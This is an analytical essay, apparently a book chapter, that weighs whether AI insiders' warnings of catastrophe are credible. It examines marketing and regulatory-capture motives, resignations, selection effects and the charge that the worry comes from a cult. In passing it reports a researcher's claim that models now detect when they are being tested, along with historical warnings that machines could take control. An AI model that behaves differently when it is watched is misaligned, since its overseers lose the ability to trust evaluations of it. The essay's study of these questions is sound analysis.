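Many sceptics think the warnings are simply good for business. The newspaper columnist Olson (2026), in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". The idea is that a product that might end the world must be very powerful, so companies had better buy it. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports that the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called an earlier industry warning "a form of bluffing", though he added that most of the people behind it meant well. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a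 planned share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read the post as either a blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing".

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, alleged a different motive in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance through rules that only large firms can afford to follow. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that Anthropic needs to keep its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Perhaps the best evidence for the charge of regulatory capture is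 Anthropic's call for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, so a crackdown would mostly hurt companies that copy Anthropic.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, thinks the companies want to avoid regulation by drawing attention away from the harms AI already does. In 2021 the European Commission's documents on AI risk didn't mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 its president repeated the extinction warning and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril adds that the executives who called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023, including Elon Musk, all ignored it.

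The sequence of events in Brussels suggests, but doesn't show, that the warning caused the weakening. The evidence from the moratorium letter applies to fewer people than it seems to, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed it. The charge of duplicity fits Musk, who launched a rival AI company that year, much better than it fits them. Kayser-Bril also notes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how cunning the AI companies are, but it could equally mean that frightening people is bad for business.

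Sacks thinks the companies are trying to get regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they are trying to escape it. Both could be partly right, since a company could want one rule and dread another, but anyone who makes the accusation should name the rule and show whom it would burden. The marketing theory also doesn't easily explain why some companies with plenty of AI to sell don't warn about the risk. Huang, of Nvidia, puts the risk by 2030 at zero, and Meta's leaders didn't sign the 2023 statement on extinction. Nor is "we have no plan for controlling it" a likely way to attract customers. After the September warnings, one US senator described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and others called for new restrictions.

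A burglar-alarm salesman has a motive to exaggerate crime, but the area may still be dangerous. Similarly, if company insiders exaggerate AI risk because they stand to gain, their warnings no longer count as evidence, but the risk could still be real.

### Evidence against interest

A statement counts for more when the speaker probably wouldn't make it without believing it. For this reason, courts give more weight to a statement that damages the person who made it.

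The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an executive whose company benefits from looking powerful has a 60% chance of warning about AI if she believes the danger is serious and a 40% chance if she doesn't. A researcher who would lose valuable shares by resigning in protest has only a 5% chance of doing so if he believes in the danger and a 0.1% chance if he doesn't. Suppose also that people in their position have a 70% chance of believing in the danger if it is real and a 40% chance if it isn't.

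| | Executive warns | Researcher resigns and warns |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor for "the speaker believes it" | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 | 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 |
| Bayes factor for "the danger is real" | 1.13 | 1.71 |

The last figure for the researcher comes from adding up the ways he might come to resign, first if the danger is real and then if it isn't:

(0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 0.1%) ÷ (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.1%) = 3.53% ÷ 2.06% ≈ 1.71

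The resignation is overwhelming evidence that the researcher is sincere but only modest evidence that he is right. People who gave away their possessions because they believed the world would end on a particular date were also sincere. A reader who began at 2% would move to 3.4% after the resignation, or to 2.2% after hearing the executive. Even if the reader were certain that the researcher was sincere, the factor could not exceed 70 ÷ 40, or 1.75, because sincere people in his position are so often wrong.

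News coverage weakens the evidence further. Among 1,000 researchers in the same position, these figures imply about 35 protest resignations if the danger were real and about 21 if it weren't. There would be at least one to report either way, so a listener learns almost nothing from hearing about one. To learn more, she needs to know how many researchers resigned and how many were in a position to.

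### People who had no stake or gave one up

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He said Google had acted very responsibly, which suggests he didn't hold a grudge. Leaving was probably not a big sacrifice, since he was 75 and had sold his small company to Google ten years earlier. But he had no product to sell, so marketing doesn't explain his warning.

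A year later, staff leaving OpenAI had much more to lose. The company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused, even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped them, so Kokotajlo kept his shares. His refusal is still strong evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the shares when he made the decision.

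In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies have a lot of information about the risks and little obligation to share it. They asked for protection from retaliation, an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and an end to agreements that forbid criticism over risks. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current ones signed anonymously.

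The most famous resignation is Jacob Coxon's, in September 2026. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. The lost shares count against the idea that Coxon was promoting Anthropic for profit, but he had other interests. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and he gained an enormous audience, which he had prepared for by giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, as Gizmodo (2026) notes.

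Coxon's inside account was also milder than the headlines. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He did have first-hand knowledge of one worrying fact, that models now detect when someone is testing them.

### Warnings that invite costly rules

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A slowdown would be extremely expensive for companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI faster.

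But they asked only for the option of a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement shows that concern about losing control of AI is widespread and respectable inside these companies, but an employee risks little by signing a statement that his employer helped to write and his chief scientist has signed.

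Sacks asks why the companies need Washington's permission to slow down, and Bolt (2026) reports his objection with approval in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The signatories answer that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. This is reasonable, since a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down without being willing to do so alone. But it doesn't excuse companies from taking some steps on their own. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved.

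Anthropic's support for a California law, SB 53, is harder to dismiss. The law requires AI developers to publish safety information and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it publicly, and OpenAI said it could "live with it" only after it passed, according to The Decoder. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they burden Anthropic and spare most startups, whereas regulatory capture should do the opposite. But the added burden is small for a company that already publishes much of this information.

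A sacrifice can also benefit the company that makes it. Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology and lost government contracts, but its Claude app later reached the top of the US app store charts. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report on Anthropic's hiring, points out that nobody outside the company can tell whether the refusal reduced its revenue.

### The interests behind reassurance

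Almost everyone in this debate benefits from being believed.

| Speaker | A convenient thing to say | A more informative thing to say |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Our models are powerful and we are the careful ones | We will stop building this until we can control it |
| Chip maker or investor | AI is safe, so spending should continue | The industry should build less |
| Practitioner | The systems I work on are harmless | My work is dangerous and I am leaving |
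| Researcher at a safety non-profit | The danger is serious and my research can reduce it | I was wrong, and donors should fund something else |
| Campaigner on present harms | Talk of extinction is a distraction | Extinction deserves some of our attention |

Huang sells the chips that AI companies buy, so his estimate of zero suits his business very well. Sacks made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. When the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", he disclosed that his firm had invested in it, Fortune (2025) reports. LeCun has left Meta to start a company based on the idea that today's language models are a dead end, so he gains if people think these models will never be clever enough to be dangerous. But he held that view long before he started the company, which suggests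 that he believes it.

Ordinary savers also have a financial reason to want reassurance about AI risk. According to an estimate in Axios, about 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a slowdown would hurt many people who have never worked in technology.

The same test applies to safety researchers. Their grants depend on donors who think AI is dangerous, and Crozier (2026) reports in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. Optimistic claims can also serve a researcher's interests. Bengio's non-profit needs money to work on the technical solution that has made him more optimistic. The sums are far smaller than those at AI companies, and many safety researchers could earn more by building AI models. But someone whose career and friendships depend on the danger being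 real would find it hard to say publicly that it isn't.

A fair reader discounts convenient statements from everybody by similar amounts, and then considers what is left. Sceptics who discount only Amodei's statements, or worriers who discount only Huang's, are using the discount to confirm what they already think.

### What silence shows

Most employees of AI companies have never warned the public about anything, but their silence may be only weak evidence that they aren't worried. Suppose a worried employee has a 3% chance of speaking out in a given year and an unworried one has no chance. A year of silence is then 97% as likely from a worried employee as from an unworried one, a Bayes factor of 0.97, which barely changes the odds that the employee is worried. Silence from people who had left OpenAI before May 2024 was even weaker evidence, because many had signed agreements that forbade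 them to criticise the company or to mention that the agreements existed.

Silence is more informative when speaking up is low-risk. An Anthropic employee who declined to sign *Pacing the Frontier* had little reason to fear annoying Amodei, who had signed it himself, so indifference or disagreement is a more likely explanation.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made it riskier for insiders to speak out. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said it fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

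Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Their letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it in his work with other companies. Korbak wrote that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the organisation OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job.

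Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the policies were. Neither account changes the probability of a catastrophe much. But the researchers fear that the way OpenAI has talked about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement over safety, and this could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who aren't sure why their colleagues were fired will probably say less, which makes their silence weaker evidence of what they think.

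### Who joins and who leaves

The opinions inside a company also depend on whom it hires. Axios reports that Anthropic's candidates all go through a culture interview, and that at least one had to say how he would feel if the company gave up AI for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Another candidate admitted he wouldn't be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked his answer. Interviews like this favour people who are already worried about AI, or who can sound worried. Some applicants to AI companies pay thousands of dollars for coaching.

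Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". They may be more concerned because they know more. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their new company as the more careful one, so its most senior people were worried before they had seen any of its models. The same pattern at a company without that history would be much better evidence that knowing more makes people more concerned.

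Departures can push opinion the other way. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 40 of them worried about catastrophe. If 25% of the worried researchers and 5% of the others leave each year, and the company hires nobody, about 17 worried and 51 unworried researchers remain after three years. The worried share falls from 40% to 25% without anyone changing their mind. If those who left all joined a more cautious competitor, opinion there would become more alarmed, again without any new evidence about AI.

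Selection can't explain why someone changes his mind while staying in the same job. Altman had long pushed for faster AI development, but after the Hugging Face break-in, which he called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", he said companies might have to slow down. He may have other motives, including a wish to slow his competitors, but his statement followed an event that outsiders can examine. An insider's view of the danger is more useful if he also says what he believed before he took the job and what he has seen since that changed his mind.

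## Test the charge that the concern comes from a cult

Some critics think the worried researchers believed AI could be catastrophic before they took the job. On this view, they got their fear from a cult-like community and would hold it whatever AI turned out to be like. Critics who call the community a cult may mean that the belief resembles apocalyptic religion, that some groups holding it control their members, or that the field's friendships, forums and funding keep out dissent. Any of these could be true without the others.

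### The resemblance to religion

The best-known version of the religious comparison comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- transhumanism (people should use technology to enhance themselves radically, for example by ending ageing)
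- Extropianism (the first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s)
- singularitarianism (self-improving AI will change the world faster than people can follow)
- cosmism (our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer it)
- rationalism (here, a community that grew up around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong, and that tries to reason better)
- effective altruism
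- longtermism (our effects on the far future are among the most important things in ethics)

Torres made the comparison in a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres argues that atheists who missed the hope and purpose of religion invented a secular replacement. Its heaven is a civilisation of trillions of "posthumans" among the stars, and its version of resurrection is freezing the dead until someone can revive them. AGI would be either a god that serves us or a demon that turns on us, and members believe they are saving the world. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, traces the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and accuses the movement of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

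Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, accepts part of this. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants to pause AI research indefinitely, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay would cost lives. They disagree about almost everything, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan likens this to how much a medieval peasant would think Republicans and Democrats have in common. But many people hold one of the seven sets of ideas without the others, and it isn't unusual for an effective altruist to worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. Someone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whether or not they accept longtermism.

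Torres also says that the movement's "doomers" and "accelerationists" share a vision of the future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. If so, that vision can't explain why the doomers are afraid, since the accelerationists hold it too. It may explain why both camps were so sure that AGI was possible and would matter enormously. Torres doesn't think AI is safe and, according to Brennan, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

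Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, has been on both sides of this accusation. He once described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", but in June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, accused people worried about AI of belonging to "apocalypse cults". He compared them to the Baptists who campaigned sincerely for Prohibition while bootleggers got rich from it. His complaint that they offer no testable hypothesis is only partly fair, since researchers can test several of the steps that would lead to extinction. Andreessen (2023) also describes AI as something people own and control "like any other technology", which assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether people could control a superintelligence.

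*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* makes a more careful comparison from inside effective altruism. A student of philosophy and religion wrote the essay for a class, then entered it in an essay contest on the movement's forum. It draws on Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who found the pattern of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books on robotics. The early writers expected God to end history and give people glorified bodies in a new world. In the robotics books, people upload their minds to a virtual paradise, and evolution, rather than God, guarantees this future.

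The student then asks why we believe climate scientists, who also predict cataclysms, but not evangelical preachers. We believe climate scientists because they describe a causal process that people can already observe, and because their forecasts have passed tests. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming and ten matched the observed rate. The student groups AI researchers with the preachers because the researchers expect a sudden break with history and have often been wrong. In 1973, the Lighthill report on British AI research recorded "a pronounced feeling of disappointment" in the field. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which cost the Japanese government $850 million, ended in failure in 1992.

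By this point the resemblance to religion adds very little to the argument. The climate scientist differs from the preacher in having a mechanism and a forecasting record, and a listener can ask for those directly. The student's case has weakened on the forecasting record, since most forecasts of AI capability in recent years have been too low. The complaint that no data set supports the probability of catastrophe has held up much better.

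Resemblance to an apocalyptic story is also a poor test, because real dangers can resemble one too. The Social Science Research Council has published a list of the stages of such a story, in which a crisis gives way to rescue and then to utopia. One of its secular examples is scientists finding a last-second way to divert an asteroid, and asteroid impacts are a real danger. Any warning of human extinction will sound apocalyptic. The bleakest AI forecasts even lack the rescue of believers that is standard in religious versions, since Yudkowsky expects believers to die with everyone else.

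### What to look for in a group

In the mid-1950s the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people in Hong Kong who had been through "thought reform" in Communist China. His book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) describes eight features of such a setting, and people have used them to assess cults ever since:

| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group decides what members hear and whom they talk to |
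| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous and prove a higher purpose |
| Demand for purity | Members must strive for a perfection that nobody reaches |
| Cult of confession | Members must expose their private faults |
| Sacred science | Nobody may question the doctrine, which also claims scientific authority |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases put an end to thought |
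| Doctrine over person | Members must disbelieve experiences that contradict the doctrine |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides whose life has value |

Several of these exist in mild forms almost everywhere. Most professions have stock phrases, and many religious congregations practise confession without trapping anyone. An outsider can most easily check for control over information, contacts and exit. Can members read critics and answer them in public? Do they have friends, work and a home outside the group? Could they leave without losing all three?

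The last answer can vary from member to member. In August 2025 Brennan published an inquiry into dysfunctional groups among rationalists, based on interviews with ten people. One of them, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, had known people who had very good experiences in organisations that badly hurt others. She said a major difference was whether people felt secure enough to push back or leave.

### The groups with documented harm

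Brennan's inquiry, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan is open about being close to the subject, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's friend. That closeness got people to talk, but it may also have made Brennan kinder to the wider community than an outsider would be.

#### The Zizians

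The most notorious group is the Zizians, a loose set of vegan anarchist transhumanists around Ziz LaSota. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, calls them a "cultlike group linked to six deaths". Two of the six dead were members. In November 2026 LaSota was awaiting trial on federal gun charges and had chosen to represent herself.

The other cases involve much graver allegations. Teresa Youngblut faces a possible death sentence over the fatal shooting of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. In July 2026 her lawyer was still seeking most of the evidence (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). He has also written that there are "reasons to question the accuracy and forthrightness" of what officers have said (Keays, *‘Substantial concerns’*, 2026). A hearing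 in late September was the first in her case for more than a year (Keays, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, 2026). In June a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents (Keays, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, 2026). These remain accusations until a court decides.

Evidence that the Zizians control their members is weaker than the headlines suggest. Brennan found that Zizians tend to cut off old friends and disappear from the internet for months. But Brennan knew of no former members to interview, and calls any account of life inside the group speculative. Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of killing a witness against several Zizians, read LaSota's blog but never met her, according to the commentator Leslie. If the accusation is true, he may have turned to violence because of ideas alone.

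Brennan attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory (the study of rational choice), which the group took to mean that you should always escalate when threatened. The case for danger from AI does not imply that rule. Belief in the danger may still have contributed, because it made everything seem important. An interviewee familiar with the Zizians called it "a story in which they matter", and in which doing strange things is justified.

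#### Leverage Research and Black Lotus

Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, fits the criteria better. Its staff lived together and mostly dated and socialised within the group. The organisation handled their meals, transport and post, and stepped in when its own psychological techniques caused a crisis. These techniques came from a homemade theory of the mind, and staff practised them on one another in sessions that could last six hours. Research teams kept their work secret, even from one another. Some researchers came to believe in demons, first as a metaphor and then more literally. Eventually, staff had to work around one another's beliefs about magic even to decide who would fetch the groceries. Anyone could leave, but some who did found themselves helpless outside.

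The people Brennan interviewed said no single leader was responsible. In the worst teams, everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator. Other teams remained fairly normal, especially those with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency.

Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, did have a dominant leader. When a follower objected to his behaviour, the leader would consult several others and send one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. He also taught that people outside the group acted from hidden selfish motives. Interviewees described sexual abuse and pressure to take drugs, though one thought the cynicism about outsiders had done the most harm. These accounts, like those about Leverage, are testimony from people who were there, not court findings.

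#### A group with the same beliefs and a better outcome

Benton House, the first rationalist group house, is a useful comparison. It aimed to recruit talented young people to the cause, and its members believed just as strongly in what was at stake. Mike Blume arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed. He used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the observable universe depended on whether he learned to program. He learned, got better, and now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health.

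So belief in the danger, even among vulnerable people, doesn't automatically produce a high-control group. Brennan thinks the difference was largely in how members spent their days. The people in Benton House learned to drive, wrote and looked for jobs, while those in the damaging groups spent ten hours at a time discussing each other's motives. But most interviewees insisted that beliefs were the core of the problem, and that isolation and manipulation alone didn't explain it. An idea like "nothing matters except preventing extinction" can justify almost any demand on a person, so a manipulative leader can do more harm with it than with most ideas.

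### The wider communities

| Group | Information | Contacts | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zizians | Little reliable evidence | Members tend to drop old friends | No known former members to ask |
| Leverage Research | Teams kept secrets from each other | Home, work, therapy and romance in one place | Possible, but hard for some |
| Berkeley rationalists | Open forums | Close-knit, but many have ordinary jobs | Free, though costly for those who rely on it for housing or friends |
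| Effective altruism | Public forum that carries harsh criticism | Members live and work in many places | Free, though some would lose a job or grant |
| AI researchers with no tie to these groups | No group to restrict it | No group to restrict them | Nothing to leave |

Brennan calls the rationalist community as a whole "remarkably functional". Yudkowsky, whose essays, *The Sequences*, brought the community together, shows little interest in running anyone's life, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation. Several interviewees nevertheless thought the essays supplied the raw material for a cult. *The Sequences* seem to promise that a learnable art of thinking will solve readers' problems and admit them to a small elite that shapes the future. This promise attracts people with severe problems, and when they find that the community consists of ordinary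 people, some look for a leader who still makes the promise.

No one knows whether rationalists produce more such groups than other people do, because nobody has counted the controlling groups among, say, yoga enthusiasts or start-up founders in the same region and compared the rates. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else and that their dysfunction is just more interesting.

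The evidence about effective altruism concerns pressure on members' opinions more than control of their lives. Torres cites a former member's report in Vox that leaders had tested a scorecard for ranking members. It subtracted points for an IQ below 120 or for work on global poverty or climate change, and added points for work on subjects like AGI safety. If the report is accurate, ambitious members had a reason to find AI worrying. Brennan agrees that effective altruists defer too much to more experienced ones, but notes that they criticise this habit themselves and that its worst result has been poorly thought-out views. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, committed an enormous fraud. This shows that a member can do great harm, but it doesn't show that the movement controls its members.

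The groups in Brennan's inquiry, including the Zizians and Leverage, probably had at most a few hundred members between them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, about 1,560 people gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if every member of those groups had published at a leading AI conference and answered the survey, they would be too few to account for that result, so the charge of high control can't explain why AI researchers are worried.

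The belief can be dangerous even without a controlling group. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* links a violent attack to "doomer" writing, although PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". People who publish warnings of extinction should take this danger seriously, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are true.

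### Whether the field keeps out dissent

A milder charge fits the facts better. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, describes an "epistemic community" rather than a cult, meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. It shows how this community sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

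They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and decides to work on the risks of AI. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Nobody forces her to do any of this, but the community supplies her reading, her career advice and her colleagues' opinions, and she could do all of it without meeting a well-informed critic. Money helped the community grow, especially in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's foundation funded many of its organisations, media and research projects.

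Every research field trains its own recruits and reviews its own papers, so a sociologist could write a similar description of string theory. AI safety is more exposed to the charge because much of its work began outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that the field's researchers escaped academia's baggage but may have lost some of its strengths. Some avoid journals because peer review takes too long, which is an ordinary complaint. Others say that outsiders wouldn't understand the work or that publishing it would be dangerous. They may sometimes be right about the danger, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch.

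A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, the field that studies present harms, mostly keep to their own field, and that the connections between the two are fragile. Critics of AI safety can therefore be as insulated from the best arguments for it as AI safety researchers are from the critics' best arguments.

There is also evidence that effective altruists are open to dissent. They gave a public platform to the student who compared them with doomsday preachers. They also disagree about how far to follow their own arguments, and speak of "getting off the crazy train" at different stops. Some accept the danger from AI but not the claim that a larger population is better, and others work on pandemics and spend a fifth of their salary on malaria nets. But publishing a critic is easier than supporting, year after year, someone whose results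 keep suggesting that the danger is small, and there is not much evidence that funders would do that.

Agreement within this network is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions, but it is still evidence, because members check each other's work.

### When a prophecy fails

A popular idea about cults is that believers become more fervent when their predictions fail. It comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. The flood didn't come. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began to seek converts, because winning others over eased the discomfort of having been wrong. Festinger called such discomfort cognitive dissonance.

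In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using newly available archives. He found that the group had been looking for converts well before the predicted date, and that after the prophecy failed it soon dissolved and Martin recanted. The researchers had also interfered with the group by fabricating psychic messages, and Henry Riecken, who co-wrote the book, posed as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, the most famous evidence that believers become more committed after a failed prophecy is close to worthless.

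In other cases, people have responded either way. The followers of William Miller expected Christ to return in 1843, then on 22 October 1844. Most gave up when the second date passed, but some decided that it had marked an event in heaven, and their successors founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

AI forecasters have revised their views in public, sometimes drastically. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 discussion transcript, Gebru asks whether Yudkowsky hadn't once expected the singularity by about then. Torres replies that this was long ago and that Yudkowsky's views changed in the early 2000s, when he began to fear that the singularity might destroy humanity. Yudkowsky had co-founded an institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, then changed its purpose to warning against doing so. The *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their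 dates both later and earlier, and have published their reasons.

But Miller's followers also changed their date, so a better test is whether good news would lower someone's probability of catastrophe. Bengio's optimism rose with his own research results, as it should if his belief responds to evidence. Yudkowsky has become steadily more pessimistic over two decades. That could be a reasonable response to faster progress in AI, or a sign that he treats every event as confirmation.

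Yudkowsky has at least accepted a deadline in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The bet is a good record of their disagreement, but it will settle very little about whether AI could end the world later. The same standard applies to sceptics. Someone who said that AI would never do advanced mathematics, and now says that advanced mathematics isn't real intelligence, has also changed the terms of a prediction.

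### What the origin of a belief can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because later evidence confirmed it, not because of the daydream. Similarly, a fear that began in science fiction or on a transhumanist mailing list could still be correct.

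There is a stronger argument that doesn't commit the fallacy. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you discovered that your own belief came from such a pill, and you had no other evidence, you should stop being sure of it, because you would have believed it however the battle had gone. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Applied to AI, it runs as follows:

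1. People in this community would fear an AI catastrophe whether or not one was likely.
2. So their fear is not evidence that one is likely.

If the debunking argument succeeds, it shows only that the community's fear is not evidence either way. Learning that a pill made you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo gives you no reason to think he won, and he did in fact lose. Similarly, a reader should return to the probability she had before she heard from the community, not drop to zero, and she can still assess the community's reasons separately.

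#### People outside the community

We can test the first step by looking at people the community didn't shape, some of whom had the same worry before the community existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines became more capable. Alan Turing had said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Both men died decades before LessWrong opened in 2009, so the rationalists didn't invent the idea. Wiener and Turing might have absorbed it from fiction, though, since the 1920 play that gave us the word "robot" ends with robots wiping out nearly all of humanity.

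Hinton is a better test because we can see what changed his mind. He had thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but in 2023 he decided they were much closer after seeing what the new language models could do. If his fear didn't depend on evidence, we would expect him to have had it all along. He had also spent his career in academia and at Google, not in the rationalist community. Many researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also put the danger well above zero in the 2023 survey.

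None of these people is completely independent of the community today. Hinton and Bengio use arguments that Bostrom and others developed, and anyone who reads the news has come across the idea. But Hinton and Bengio had the technical knowledge to reject those arguments, as colleagues like LeCun did, so their agreement is closer to an expert check of the arguments than to a repetition of them.

Some invented figures show how much the difference matters. Suppose that 80% of people who joined the community in their teens would be alarmed whether or not the danger was real, a Bayes factor of 1. Suppose that 30% of outside researchers who examined the arguments would be alarmed if it was real and 15% if it wasn't, a factor of 2. If a listener can't tell which sort of person is speaking and thinks both equally likely, the factor is:

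(0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30%) ÷ (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 15%) = 55% ÷ 47.5% ≈ 1.16

So the strength of this charge depends partly on how a speaker came to be worried. The debunking argument works quite well against someone who got involved at 18 wanting a grand cause, but badly against someone who resisted the idea for years before accepting it.

### The professional culture of practitioners

Practitioners also learn what to think from the people around them. Gebru recalled in the 2023 discussion that many people in the field used to laugh at Elon Musk when he compared AI to summoning the devil. Laughter is an easy and effective way to enforce an opinion. A graduate student who hears her supervisor joke about killer robots learns that asking about the danger would make her look naive, even if nobody in the room has examined the arguments.

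Researchers had good reasons to form this habit. Funding for AI research in Britain collapsed after the Lighthill report, and another slump followed around the end of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Researchers learned that grand claims about thinking machines could ruin a career, and for years many avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence." Their caution protected the field from its own hype, but it took hold decades before today's systems existed, so it can't be evidence of how dangerous they are.

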